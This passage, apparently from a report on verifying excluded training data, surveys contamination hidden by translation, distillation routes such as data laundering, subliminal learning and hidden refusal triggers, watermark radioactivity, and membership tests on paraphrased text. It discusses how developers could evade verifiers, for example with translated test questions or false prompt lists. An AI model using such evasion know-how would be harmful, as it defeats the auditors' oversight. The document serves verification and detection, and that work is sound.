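Yao and colleagues then tried three existing contamination tests on the models. One removes the answer options from a question and checks whether the model can reproduce them. On MMLU, the clean Llama model scored 10% on this test, the one trained on English questions scored 73%, and those trained on translations scored between 2% and 5%. A verifier relying on this test would have rated the models trained on translations as less contaminated than the clean one. The other two tests mostly failed to detect even the English contamination, so their failure on translations is only weak evidence about the effect of translation.

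Their own test replaces each question's wrong options with correct answers to other questions. A model that has learned the material should do better on this version, because some of the new options have nothing to do with the question. A model that has memorized the answers has memorized every option as a correct answer, so it struggles to choose between them. They report that the test identified the models trained on translations.

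Translated tests are also common for innocent reasons. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) surveyed language-model tests and found that 56% of the dataset-language pairs it covered rely on translated content. It also cites evidence of transfer in the other direction, from English questions to scores on their translations.

### A test that compares answers across languages

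In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four open models on English training questions plus Arabic translations of 0, 10, 50 or 100% of the MMLU test questions. Each model's accuracy on the English test rose with each increase in that percentage.

They then ran two English contamination probes. TS-Guessing shuffles the answer options, hides a wrong one and has the model fill it in. If the model gives the option's original position, it may have memorized the test. Llama did this 64% of the time at half exposure, compared with 25% expected by chance, but the other three models were mostly near or below chance. Min-K%++ tests for unusually confident predictions of a text's tokens. It scored between 0.33 and 0.44 on MMLU, where 0.5 means that it separates seen from unseen questions no better than chance.

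Abbas and colleagues did not run the probes on models exposed to the English test questions, so the probes might have failed even without translation. The 73% and 2–5% figures from Yao's group are better evidence that translation itself can hide contamination.

As an alternative, Abbas and colleagues propose Translation-Aware Contamination Detection. The verifier puts each question to the model in English, Arabic and French, with the options shuffled, and calculates the cross-lingual consistency

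CLC = (number of questions with the same answer in all three languages) / (number of questions).

A model that has absorbed the questions in one language should answer them the same way in the others. If it guessed independently each time, the second and third answers would each match the first a quarter of the time, so all three would match with probability 1/16, or about 0.06.

| Model | English MMLU accuracy, no Arabic | English MMLU accuracy, all Arabic | CLC, no Arabic | CLC, half | CLC, all |
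|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.305 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% | 0.176 | 0.526 | 0.345 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% | 0.274 | 0.723 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% | 0.090 | 0.799 | 0.490 |

Consistency rose with exposure, but the size of the rise didn't match the gain in accuracy. Mistral gained the most accuracy but showed the smallest rise in consistency. In every model except Gemma, consistency was lower at full exposure than at half, although Mistral's drop was tiny.

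A more basic difficulty is that consistency can be high for other reasons. Gemma gave the same answer in all three languages to 85% of the questions but got only about 28% of them right, so it must have given the same wrong answer to more than half of them. A model that always chose option A would have a perfect CLC of 1. An uncontaminated model that answered 90% of questions correctly in each language would have a CLC of at least 0.9³, or 0.73, if its errors were independent. A verifier who compared a strong model with the 1/16 baseline would therefore flag it just because it answers well.

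The paper acknowledges that the method is a diagnostic and can't establish what was in the training data. It also notes that adding Arabic questions increased the total amount of fine-tuning, which might account for some of the changes. The comparison with a clean version of each model is more informative than the baseline, but an outside verifier would rarely have a clean version. A verifier with a training transcript could calculate the CLC at successive checkpoints and look for a sudden rise, although the study didn't test this.

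The researchers also tested the models on XQuAD, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, so having seen the question beforehand matters less. Scores rose for two models, fluctuated for Qwen, and collapsed for Mistral at full exposure.

### Duplicates and more capable models

Larger models seem to depend less on exact wording. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) made altered copies of 1,000 English web documents. Some copies had 5% of their characters replaced or 5% of their words missing, some had every other letter capitalized, and some were translations into Chinese, French or German. For each text, they calculated the gradient, which gives the direction that training on the text would move the model's weights. They measured the cosine similarity between each document's gradient and the gradients of its altered copies.

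In weak models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English documents. They mostly reflected the language and the capital letters. In more capable models, the two gradients pointed in much more similar directions. This effect grew during training and appeared earlier in larger models.

Kazdan and colleagues express the consequence as an effective number of documents,

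n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K),

where n is the number of documents, K the number of different meanings among them, and ρ the similarity between the gradients of two texts with the same meaning. Take ten versions of one document, so that n = 10 and K = 1. If ρ is 0.1, the ten count as about 5.3 independent documents. If ρ is 0.9, they count as about 1.1, and the model treats ten rewrites almost like ten copies.

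For a verifier, this suggests that a translation will become a better substitute for the excluded original as models improve, but the evidence is indirect. Similar gradients mean that one training step on either text would change the weights in a similar way, but they don't show that the model could answer questions afterwards. The study tested no paraphrases, and its training runs used exact repeats as a stand-in for rewrites because the researchers couldn't afford to train models large enough to recognize rewrites as equivalent. Kimi K2 also benefited more from ten rewordings than from ten repetitions, which we wouldn't expect if capable models treated rewrites as copies.

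The same study compared the embeddings of 192 million documents from a deduplicated web collection. In larger samples, the typical document's nearest neighbour was more similar to it. Beyond about 10 million documents, this similarity increased faster than the trend in smaller samples predicted. In a fully synthetic collection of rewritten web pages, the faster increase began at about 1 million documents. Verifiers should therefore expect more close matches per document, and probably more false alarms, in large or synthetic datasets.

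### Dilution in long training runs

Many of the experiments above trained the model on text with a high concentration of rewrites. There is good evidence that models can forget text that makes up only a tiny share of a long training run.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted test questions from seven benchmarks into ordinary training data between 4 and 144 times each. After training on about 20 tokens per weight, the amount given by the "Chinchilla" rule of thumb, a model with 1.6 billion weights scored 52% on questions that were not inserted, 68% on questions inserted four times and 95% on questions inserted 144 times.

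Longer training removed the advantage. For a model with 124 million weights trained on 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, repeating the test questions 12 times made no measurable difference. When the researchers put all the test questions early in the run, even 144 repetitions had no lasting effect after the model trained on clean data amounting to another five times the Chinchilla amount. They also added test questions four times to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Accuracy rose by 17 points, but 87% of the gain disappeared during the first 13% of the remaining training. These conditions are realistic because many current models train on ten times the Chinchilla amount or more.

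*The Contamination Paradox* tries to reconcile this with the many studies in which contamination had large effects. It argues that memorization depends on a model's capacity (its number of weights) and its incentive (how much memorizing the test would reduce the training loss). The paper relates benchmark scores to the "dose", the share of training tokens that come from the test. One copy of 10,000 test questions, about half a million tokens, is a dose of 0.003% in a run of 15.5 billion tokens and 0.0003% in a run ten times longer. The model gains less by remembering the questions in the longer run, but a larger model has more room to remember them. In the experiments by Bordt's group, four repetitions in the same 7 billion tokens gave an advantage of 5 points in the smallest model and 20 in the largest.

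So a few stray paraphrases in the first weeks of a long run probably have little effect on their own. Rewrites near the end of training may matter more, because little clean data follows them. Bordt and colleagues also found that models remembered questions best when the repetitions were spread throughout training, roughly as different accounts of the same fact would be in web data. They used only exact copies, so it is unknown whether models would forget varied wordings as quickly. A verifier with a training transcript can at least check the matches near the end most closely.

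## Text written by a model trained on the excluded material

The rewrites described so far began with a person or program reading the source. In distillation, a teacher model that has already learned the excluded material writes training text for a student model, so nobody needs the source at that stage. If the teacher writes out the excluded facts, the student's dataset contains ordinary rewrites, which a search by meaning could find. But in several experiments, text on other subjects passed on part of what the teacher had learned, so the student's dataset need not contain any document that corresponds to an excluded one.

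### Training on a teacher's text or its probabilities

In the simpler kind of distillation, the developer trains the student on text that the teacher generates in response to prompts. This works with any model that the developer can query, including another company's product.

The other kind uses the teacher's output probabilities. At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The student learns to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities instead of predicting the one token that comes next. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, write the loss at one position as

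L = T² Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ), with Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the teacher's score for token i, Pᵢ is its probability, and Qᵢ is the student's probability, calculated in the same way from the student's scores. T is the temperature, and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The loss is zero when the two lists agree.

Suppose the student's dataset includes the sentence "The clock tower of Veldmoor dates from the eighteenth century." After "dates from", a teacher that has read the original might give "1742" a probability of 0.6, "the" 0.3 and "about" 0.1. If the student's probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the loss with T = 1 is

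0.6 log(0.6/0.1) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.76.

To lower it, the student has to make "1742" more likely. The exact date appears nowhere in the dataset's text, and a search would find only a vague sentence about the tower.

The sentence doesn't even have to be about Veldmoor. A model uses the same weights for every subject, so training it to imitate the teacher on one text also changes its output on others. In a classification experiment in *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), a student could partly recognize a class that the researchers had left out of its training inputs. Performance fell sharply when they also deleted that class from the teacher's probabilities for the other inputs.

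### Benchmark answers learned from other questions

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, tested this route on benchmarks. They trained a teacher on the test questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each. They then trained a student on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, with the loss

L = (1 − α) L_hard + α L_soft,

where L_hard measures the student's error on the correct MedMCQA answers and L_soft measures its distance from the teacher's scores. At α = 1, the student only imitates the teacher.

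The smallest student was a two-layer version of BERT, an older language model. It scored 73.94% on GPQA without training on any GPQA questions. When trained on MedMCQA without the teacher, the same model scored 25.76%, about the same as guessing. The table shows single runs under other conditions, all with α = 1.

| Training of the two-layer BERT student | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20,000 MedMCQA questions | 74.75% |
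| 500 MedMCQA questions | 48.99% |
| Random characters in place of the answer options | 56.57% |
| The same string of a's for every answer option | 50.00% |
| Fifth student in a chain, each one teaching the next | 72.22% |

MedMCQA overlaps with GPQA in subject. Mansurov and colleagues found 47 pairs of questions from the two sets with a cosine similarity above 0.5. But they found only two such pairs between GPQA and RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and a student trained on RACE still scored 69.16%.

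These results show that the route exists, but they indicate little about how much information it can carry. The answers to 198 four-option questions contain about 400 bits, as much as about 50 characters of plain text. The students were also classifiers, which only choose among options. LLaMA models with 1 and 3 billion weights scored between 30% and 39% on GPQA after distillation from contaminated teachers, but the main results include no LLaMA student with a clean teacher for comparison.

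A follow-up, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), used newer language models and included that comparison. It trained students on either number sequences written by the teacher or the teacher's answers to Dolly, a set of general instructions. The table gives the accuracy of a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion weights, trained only on the teacher's text.

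| Test and training text | Before distillation | Clean teacher | Teacher trained on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, number sequences | 26.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% |
| GPQA, Dolly answers | 26.3% | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, number sequences | 50.0% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, Dolly answers | 50.0% | 49.2% | 57.3% |

On GPQA, the difference between the two teachers is three questions out of 198 for number sequences and ten for Dolly answers. The standard error of a single score is about 3 percentage points, so the first difference could easily be chance. The ARC-Challenge differences are larger, but that teacher had trained only on the benchmark's training questions, so the student learned something about answering such questions and can't have learned the test answers. Neither Gemma student in the study gained as much as one point on ARC-Challenge.

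### Preferences learned from numbers

The number sequences come from an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, the researchers prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned a student model on the continuations, which never mentioned the trait, and then asked the student about its favourite animal. Students sometimes named the teacher's favourite. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

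Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when their starting weights were independent. Their mathematical analysis suggests why. If both start from the same weights, then under certain conditions a training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any text, moves the student in roughly the direction the teacher had moved.

Later work weakens this condition but does not remove it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, fine-tuned small Pythia and OLMo models to prefer an animal, had them generate numbers, and trained student models on those numbers. They counted the runs in which a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

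| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models is possible, but it is rarer and much weaker than between related models. It may be easier through ordinary prose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

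Reading the number sequences one at a time would not help a verifier much. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the Pythia data with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number, 40% to 92% of the effect remained. With the same replacement in OLMo, only 5% to 36% remained.

A trait such as a preference for cats, though, contains much less information than a body of facts. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student acquires the trait by learning a single direction to add to its internal state, and it is hard to see how one direction could carry the steps of a laboratory protocol. The paper also reports that the effect occurs only with low-rank training, which updates a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues observed it when they trained all of a model's weights. None of these experiments shows a student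 learning a document's contents from numbers.

### What students fail to inherit

There is also good evidence that distillation doesn't pass on everything the original model learned. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They then applied unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model bad at something, in this case Korean. Unlearning alone is shallow, because the model quickly recovered its Korean when they fine-tuned it on Korean text.

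Next they trained a new student, starting from random weights, to match the unlearned model's output probabilities. The student relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without any Korean. The distillation text came from the original training data, which was half Korean, so the student had Korean documents in its dataset but did not learn the language well from them. When a student is trained this way, the teacher's output probabilities can affect what it learns more than the text does.

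The student's starting weights also matter. Lee and colleagues trained the original bilingual model to imitate a model that had never been trained on Korean. Its outputs became nearly identical to that model's, but it still relearned Korean quickly. A verifier who is told that a developer distilled a model from a teacher not trained on the excluded material should therefore ask what weights the student started from.

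On WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge used in *Deep Ignorance*, the method made a model with 2 billion weights more resistant to relearning. It also lowered the model's MMLU score by about 5 points, and other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled on too little text.

All of this depends on the teacher no longer showing the unwanted knowledge, because a teacher that still answers questions about it would pass it on.

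Borkar and colleagues studied memorized text by fine-tuning a 12-billion-weight Pythia teacher on a million web passages, then distilling it into a 1.4-billion-weight student. A passage counted as memorized if a model, given 50 tokens of it, produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that an ordinary fine-tuned model of the student's size had not. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities inherited 18 of them, and one trained on text the teacher wrote inherited 50.

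Those numbers are low even though the first student trained on the teacher's own documents and the second on the teacher's continuations of their opening lines. But exact recitation is a narrow test, because a student could know who built Veldmoor's tower without being able to recite the sentence. Borkar and colleagues also cite earlier work on translation models in which students typically did inherit their teacher's memorized text. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that distillation alone gives the teacher's training data only limited privacy.

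Much seems to depend on what the developer asks the teacher. In their follow-up, Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a hidden trigger. The most effective trigger, built from common words such as "name" and "many", made the teachers refuse at least 99% of the time. Students refused at most 3% of triggered requests when trained on the teachers' text, but between 19% and 85.5% when trained on the teachers' probabilities for Dolly prompts.

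Knowledge of a specialist paper is probably like the trigger in that it hardly affects a model's output until a prompt touches on the subject. If so, soup recipes written by a teacher are unlikely to pass on much virology, but ten thousand biology lessons might pass on a lot. A teacher that refuses hazardous questions won't write out the answers, though it might still explain the background. Nobody appears to have measured how much of a technical document passes to a student in each of these cases.

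### Records of the generator

A verifier who finds synthetic text in a declared dataset could ask the developer for several things:

- the identity of the generator, down to a hash of the exact weights
- the generator's own training record, including any filtering
- the prompts, with any documents placed in them, and the sampling settings
- everything the student received, including output probabilities and scores

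A verifier needs the prompts even if the generator was not trained on the excluded material. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt, so such a generator could paraphrase an excluded paper if its prompt contained the paper. The verifier can search prompts by meaning in the same way as training documents.

The developer might submit a false list of prompts. A verifier who has the generator's weights could test the list by rerunning a random sample of prompts with the recorded settings and comparing the outputs. This would take far less compute than retraining a segment, though small hardware differences could change some of the text. If the generator runs on another company's servers, the verifier would need that company's help.

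A record of the text alone may not be enough. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote its own training text by continuing ordinary web passages, and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each token, so a dataset from such a run contains nothing the teacher wrote. The transcript would have to include the probabilities, or enough information to recalculate them. As with reinforcement learning, Choi and colleagues' seed rule can't cover such text.

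Even a thorough examination of the generator's behaviour can't replace its training record. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teacher models on documents that stated a preference either at the start or at the end. Both groups of teachers showed about the same preference, but those whose documents stated it at the start passed much less of it on to their student models. The researchers conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires examining its training data too.

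The same questions apply to the generator's teacher. In the *Data Laundering* experiment, the benchmark answers survived five rounds of distillation with little loss, so checking only one level up would have missed the source. Mansurov and colleagues recommend using teachers trained on known datasets, such as those of the open LLM360 project. Attested reports like those in *PAL\*M* could link each model to the next, but only if every developer in the chain produced them. If the records are incomplete, it is safer to assume that the generator learned the excluded material, and the verifier then has to judge the prompts and outputs.

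### Watermarks that remain in the student

A developer might not declare the teacher model. *Watermark Basins* (2026) notes that AI companies have reported others collecting their models' reasoning at scale to train competitors, and a developer who did this would have a reason to hide it. If the teacher's owner watermarked its text, the student model may carry a trace of the watermark. Researchers call watermarks that leave such a trace "radioactive".

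Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) used a common type of watermark in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. Before the teacher picks a token, software combines the previous two tokens with a secret key and uses the result to mark a quarter of the vocabulary as "green". It then raises the scores of the green tokens, so the teacher picks them more often. Anyone with the key can work out which tokens were green at each position and count how many appear in the text.

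A student trained on this text acquires a slight preference for the same tokens after the same pairs of words. The teacher's owner can detect this preference by feeding watermarked text through the student and recording the token to which the student assigns the highest probability at each position. A model that never trained on the teacher's text should predict a green token about a quarter of the time, or 56,250 times in 225,000 predictions, with a standard deviation of about 205. A count of about 57,130, or 25.4%, would have a p-value of about 10⁻⁵, the chance of a count at least that high if the student had not trained on watermarked text.

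The test is valid only if it skips repeated word combinations and tokens that the student could have copied from watermarked text in its context. Without these exclusions, Sander and colleagues got p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had not been trained on watermarked text.

Llama 2 generated 100,000 watermarked instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens in total, and Llama 1 was fine-tuned on mixtures of these and unwatermarked ones. The table gives the share of watermarked data in each test and the resulting p-value.

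| Access to the student | Owner kept the text it generated for the developer | Owner has no such record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% of data: below 10⁻³⁰ | 5% of data: below 10⁻⁵ |
| Queries only | 1% of data: below 10⁻¹⁰ | About 10% of data: below 10⁻⁵ |

The percentages are shares of a small fine-tuning dataset, and the same number of tokens would be a tiny part of a full training run. In a test with 10% watermarked data, further fine-tuning on human-written text weakened the trace, raising the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. A student trained on watermarked English text showed a very strong trace in English, but the p-value was about 10⁻² in the language with the weakest trace. Sander and colleagues expect rephrasing the watermarked text to weaken the trace as well.

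*TextSeal* (2026) reports that student models gained about as much on GSM-8K from watermarked reasoning as from unmarked reasoning. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a student model picked up a detectable mark even though it saw no text from the teacher and learned only from the scores the teacher gave its answers.

All of these tests depend on the teacher's owner, who must add the watermark before generating the text and then either share the key or run the test. The owner of a commercial model may be glad to help expose a competitor. But if a developer trains one model on everything and distils it into a second model that it presents as clean, the teacher's owner is the one under suspicion. A verifier would then need a rule requiring developers to watermark their internal models too.

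A positive watermark test indicates that the student model trained on the teacher model's text. It does not show whether the teacher was trained on the excluded material or whether its text covered that material. The student may also have picked up the text from public web pages. A negative result means little unless the verifier knows that the suspected teacher's text was watermarked.

### Disclosure rules for synthetic data

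Some laws already require developers to disclose information about synthetic data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out its form. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists synthetic data among the sources on which providers must give information. The required detail varies by source, to protect trade secrets.

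California's Assembly Bill 2013, now *Civil Code section 3111*, covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. It required developers to post documentation of their training data, including a high-level summary of the datasets, by 1 January 2026. Developers that used synthetic data generation must include information about it, according to *Assembly Bill 2013 Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency*, a guide by the compliance company Securiti. The law exempts systems made for national security that only federal bodies can use. It has no exemption for trade secrets, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law.

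A verifier could learn from disclosures like these that a generator exists and perhaps which one to ask about. But the developer writes them for the general public, and a summary can't replace the generator's prompts, outputs and training record. Even an honest developer may be unable to supply the training record, because the company that made the generator has never released it.

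## Membership and completion tests on rewritten text

A verifier who has only the finished model can't search the training data or repeat any of the training. If they hold the excluded documents, they can run a membership test, which checks the model's output on those documents for signs that it trained on them. Most membership tests rely on a model predicting a text better after training on it. The verifier doesn't need the weights, but does need the probability the model gives each token.

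### How the tests score a text

The simplest test uses the loss,

L(x) = −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where t₁ to t_N are the tokens of text x, and p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A low loss suggests that the model trained on the text.

Some texts have a low loss because they are easy to predict, such as standard legal wording. The ratio test corrects for this by dividing by the loss of a reference model, ideally one that never trained on the text:

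Ratio(x) = L(x) / L_ref(x).

Min-K% looks only at the tokens that the model found least likely:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), summed over the K% of tokens with the lowest probability,

where E is the number of those tokens. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few surprising tokens, such as names and dates, and training on the text makes them less surprising.

Suppose a five-token text about Veldmoor ends in the date 1742. Before training, the model gives the first four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, and the date 0.02. After training, the date's probability rises to 0.4 and the others stay the same. The reference model's loss is 1.5.

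| Score | Before training | After training | Sign of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.09 | 0.49 | Low |
| Ratio | 0.73 | 0.33 | Low |
| Min-K%, with K = 20 | −3.91 | −0.92 | High |

In a completion test, the verifier gives the model the start of a text and compares its continuation with the real one. The strictest version requires an exact match. A looser version calculates

similarity = 1 − (number of token edits needed) / (length of the real continuation),

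so a 50-token continuation that needs ten edits scores 0.8. A successful completion doesn't prove that the exact text was in the data, because models can also complete texts whose exact copies the developer deleted before training.

Researchers usually summarize a test's accuracy as its AUC. This is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen text from the training data as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

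To judge a single document, the verifier also needs a threshold score for flagging it. The threshold determines the false-positive rate, which is the share of texts outside the training data that the test flags, and the true-positive rate, which is the share of training texts that it flags. A verifier who might accuse a developer of breaking a promise needs a very low false-positive rate, and even a test with a good AUC may flag few training texts at such a strict threshold.

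### Mosaic memory

A fuzzy duplicate is a copy with some of its tokens changed. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) studied whether such copies help a model memorize the original. They focused on copyright traps, unique made-up passages that an author hides in a text to find out later whether a model trained on it. A developer's deduplication software can easily remove exact repeats of a trap, so the researchers tried fuzzy duplicates instead.

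Researchers put one 100-token trap into each of 100 public-domain books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on the books once. They then used the ratio test to distinguish these traps from 100 similar passages they had left out.

| Copies of each trap in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| One exact copy and nine with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| One exact copy and nine with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
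| One exact copy only | 0.59 |

The AUC of 0.90 is the upper limit for ten insertions. Replacing four tokens in nine of the copies barely lowered it, so the model was combining what the different versions had in common. With about a third of the tokens replaced, the altered copies still raised the AUC to 0.68, from the 0.59 that the exact copy gave on its own. The 0.59 also shows how hard it is to detect a passage the model has trained on only once.

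In the later journal paper, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), they express the contribution of a fuzzy duplicate as a fraction of an exact copy. They first measure the AUC with one exact copy and nine altered ones. They then find the number of exact copies, ν, that would give the same AUC, and calculate

ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1).

Both the numerator and the denominator leave out the exact copy that is always present. In one run with 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, the AUC matched that of 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was 5.36/9, or about 0.6.

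In GPT-Neo 1.3B, an older open model, a copy with 5 tokens replaced counted for about 0.8 of an exact copy (ρ ≈ 0.8). Across four models from different developers, ρ was 0.60 to 0.65 with 10 tokens replaced and 0.13 to 0.19 with 50 replaced. The choice of test made almost no difference; with 20 tokens replaced, the loss, ratio and Min-K% tests all gave a ρ of about 0.45.

### Wording and meaning

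The same paper also tested paraphrases. Three language models each rewrote the passages, and the researchers trained GPT-Neo 1.3B on the original and nine paraphrases of each passage. The last column of the table converts ρ back into the number of exact copies that would have had the same effect as all ten texts.

| Paraphrases by | Tokens shared with the original | Four-token runs shared | ρ | Equivalent exact copies |
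|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 8 | 0.13 | 2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 56 | 16 | 0.21 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 29 | 0.34 | 4.1 |

Paraphrases that shared more wording with the original contributed more to its memorization. Replacing 15 tokens with random ones, which badly damages the meaning, gave a ρ of 0.43, higher than any of the paraphrases. When the researchers replaced 10 tokens, words that fitted the context gave 0.65 and random words gave 0.54. Meaning therefore had some effect, but a smaller one than replacing five more tokens.

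In the 2024 paper, Shilov and colleagues found that models memorized text better when the replacements fitted the context, and took this as a sign that coherent meaning mattered. Later measurements suggest that the effect is real but small, and the researchers conclude that models mostly memorize wording.

The evidence for this conclusion is limited. Three sets of paraphrases are too few to separate the effect of shared wording from other differences between the three writers. The models had at most 2.7 billion weights, and the researchers trained them further on the books rather than from scratch. They say that larger models might behave differently, which would fit Kazdan and colleagues' gradient measurements.

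This kind of memorization is also different from learning facts. Varied wordings helped models learn facts in the biography experiments, but they left a weaker trace of the original text in the mosaic-memory experiments. A set of paraphrases might therefore teach a model more than the original would and still be harder to detect with a test that uses the original text.

Completion tests seem to stop detecting rewritten training text sooner than membership tests do. Shilov and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the first 50 tokens of each passage and measured how similar the next 50 tokens the models generated were to the real continuation.

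| Training data | Similarity, 1.3 billion weights | Similarity, 2.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.209 | 0.336 |
| One exact copy and nine with 10 tokens replaced | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| One exact copy and nine with 50 tokens replaced | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| One exact copy only | 0.115 | 0.106 |

When half the tokens were replaced, the completions were about as close to the original as after a single exact copy. The ratio test still detected a difference in the smaller model, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.61 for the single copy. A failed completion is therefore weaker evidence than a normal loss that a text was absent from the training data, even when the text has not been paraphrased.

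*Hubble* (2025) tested memory for wording more directly. The researchers put one sentence from each pair of paraphrases in the training data, then checked which of the two the model rated as more likely. Models began to rate the inserted version as more likely after as few as four repetitions. A verifier who had the exact paraphrase a developer used could test for this effect, but verifiers normally have only the original, which a model trained on the paraphrase would not have seen.

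### Models trained only on paraphrases

The mosaic-memory experiments always included an exact copy of the passage, so they don't show what happens when a model trains on rewrites alone. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*. They imagined a court in which a copyright holder offers a membership test as evidence, the accused developer may have paraphrased the work before training, and the judge can't see the training data.

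The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B for three passes over texts from five sources: arXiv, Wikipedia, PubMed, general web pages and the forum Hacker News. They trained other copies of the model on paraphrases of the same texts, then tested every model with the original wording. The table gives averages over the five sources for models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The last two columns give the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

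| Test | AUC, trained on originals | AUC, trained on paraphrases | Texts caught, originals | Texts caught, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 0.88 | 0.71 | 17% | 6% |
| Loss | 0.67 | 0.57 | 3% | 2% |
| Min-K%++ (a refinement of Min-K%) | 0.63 | 0.55 | 3% | 2% |
| Min-K% | 0.56 | 0.53 | 5% | 2% |
| Word counts, without using the model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1% | 1% |

Four other tests had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.68 on models trained on the originals, and between 0.56 and 0.59 on those trained on the paraphrases. The ratio test did best throughout, but training on the paraphrases cut its advantage over guessing by almost half and its detections at the strict threshold by about two-thirds.

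With full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, the tests worked better in every case. Paraphrasing still made them less accurate, but the AUC stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. Ertan and colleagues argue that this is poor evidence for a court, because paraphrasing shifts the scores and makes any fixed threshold unreliable. A verifier who only wants to decide which documents to investigate further has less need for a reliable threshold and could make some use of an AUC of 0.75.

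Ertan and colleagues also claim that the models kept the knowledge in the paraphrased texts, but their evidence for this is weaker. Three language models graded each model's answers to 325 questions, and the average score was 47.8 before fine-tuning, 49.5 after training on the originals and 52.8 after training on the paraphrases. Since even training on the originals raised the score by less than two points, the questions were not a sensitive measure of what the models had learned. The experiment shows that paraphrasing weakens the tests, but it doesn't establish how much of the content the models could use.

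### Near-duplicate families

Shared wording can also cause the opposite error, in which a test flags a document that was never in the training data. News agencies sell one story to many papers, websites copy each other, and editors make small changes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, call such a group of texts a family. (They are not the group that deleted sequences from its training data and retrained.)

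Researchers normally set a test's threshold using texts that have neither an exact copy nor a near-copy in the training data. In real data, a text may be absent while its near-copies are present. To separate the effect of a passage from that of its near-copies, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on news articles many times. In each run, they randomly included or left out the exact passage under test, and in half of the runs they included its near-copies. They set the threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate when neither was present.

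The table shows how often tests wrongly reported that the exact passage was in the data.

| What the training data contained | Test | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| No relatives, because the passage had none | Loss | 1.2% |
| Relatives sharing wording | Loss | 88% |
| Relatives sharing wording, repeat run | Loss | 98% |
| Relatives sharing wording, repeat run | Min-K% | 97% |
| Paraphrases sharing almost no wording | Loss | 10% |

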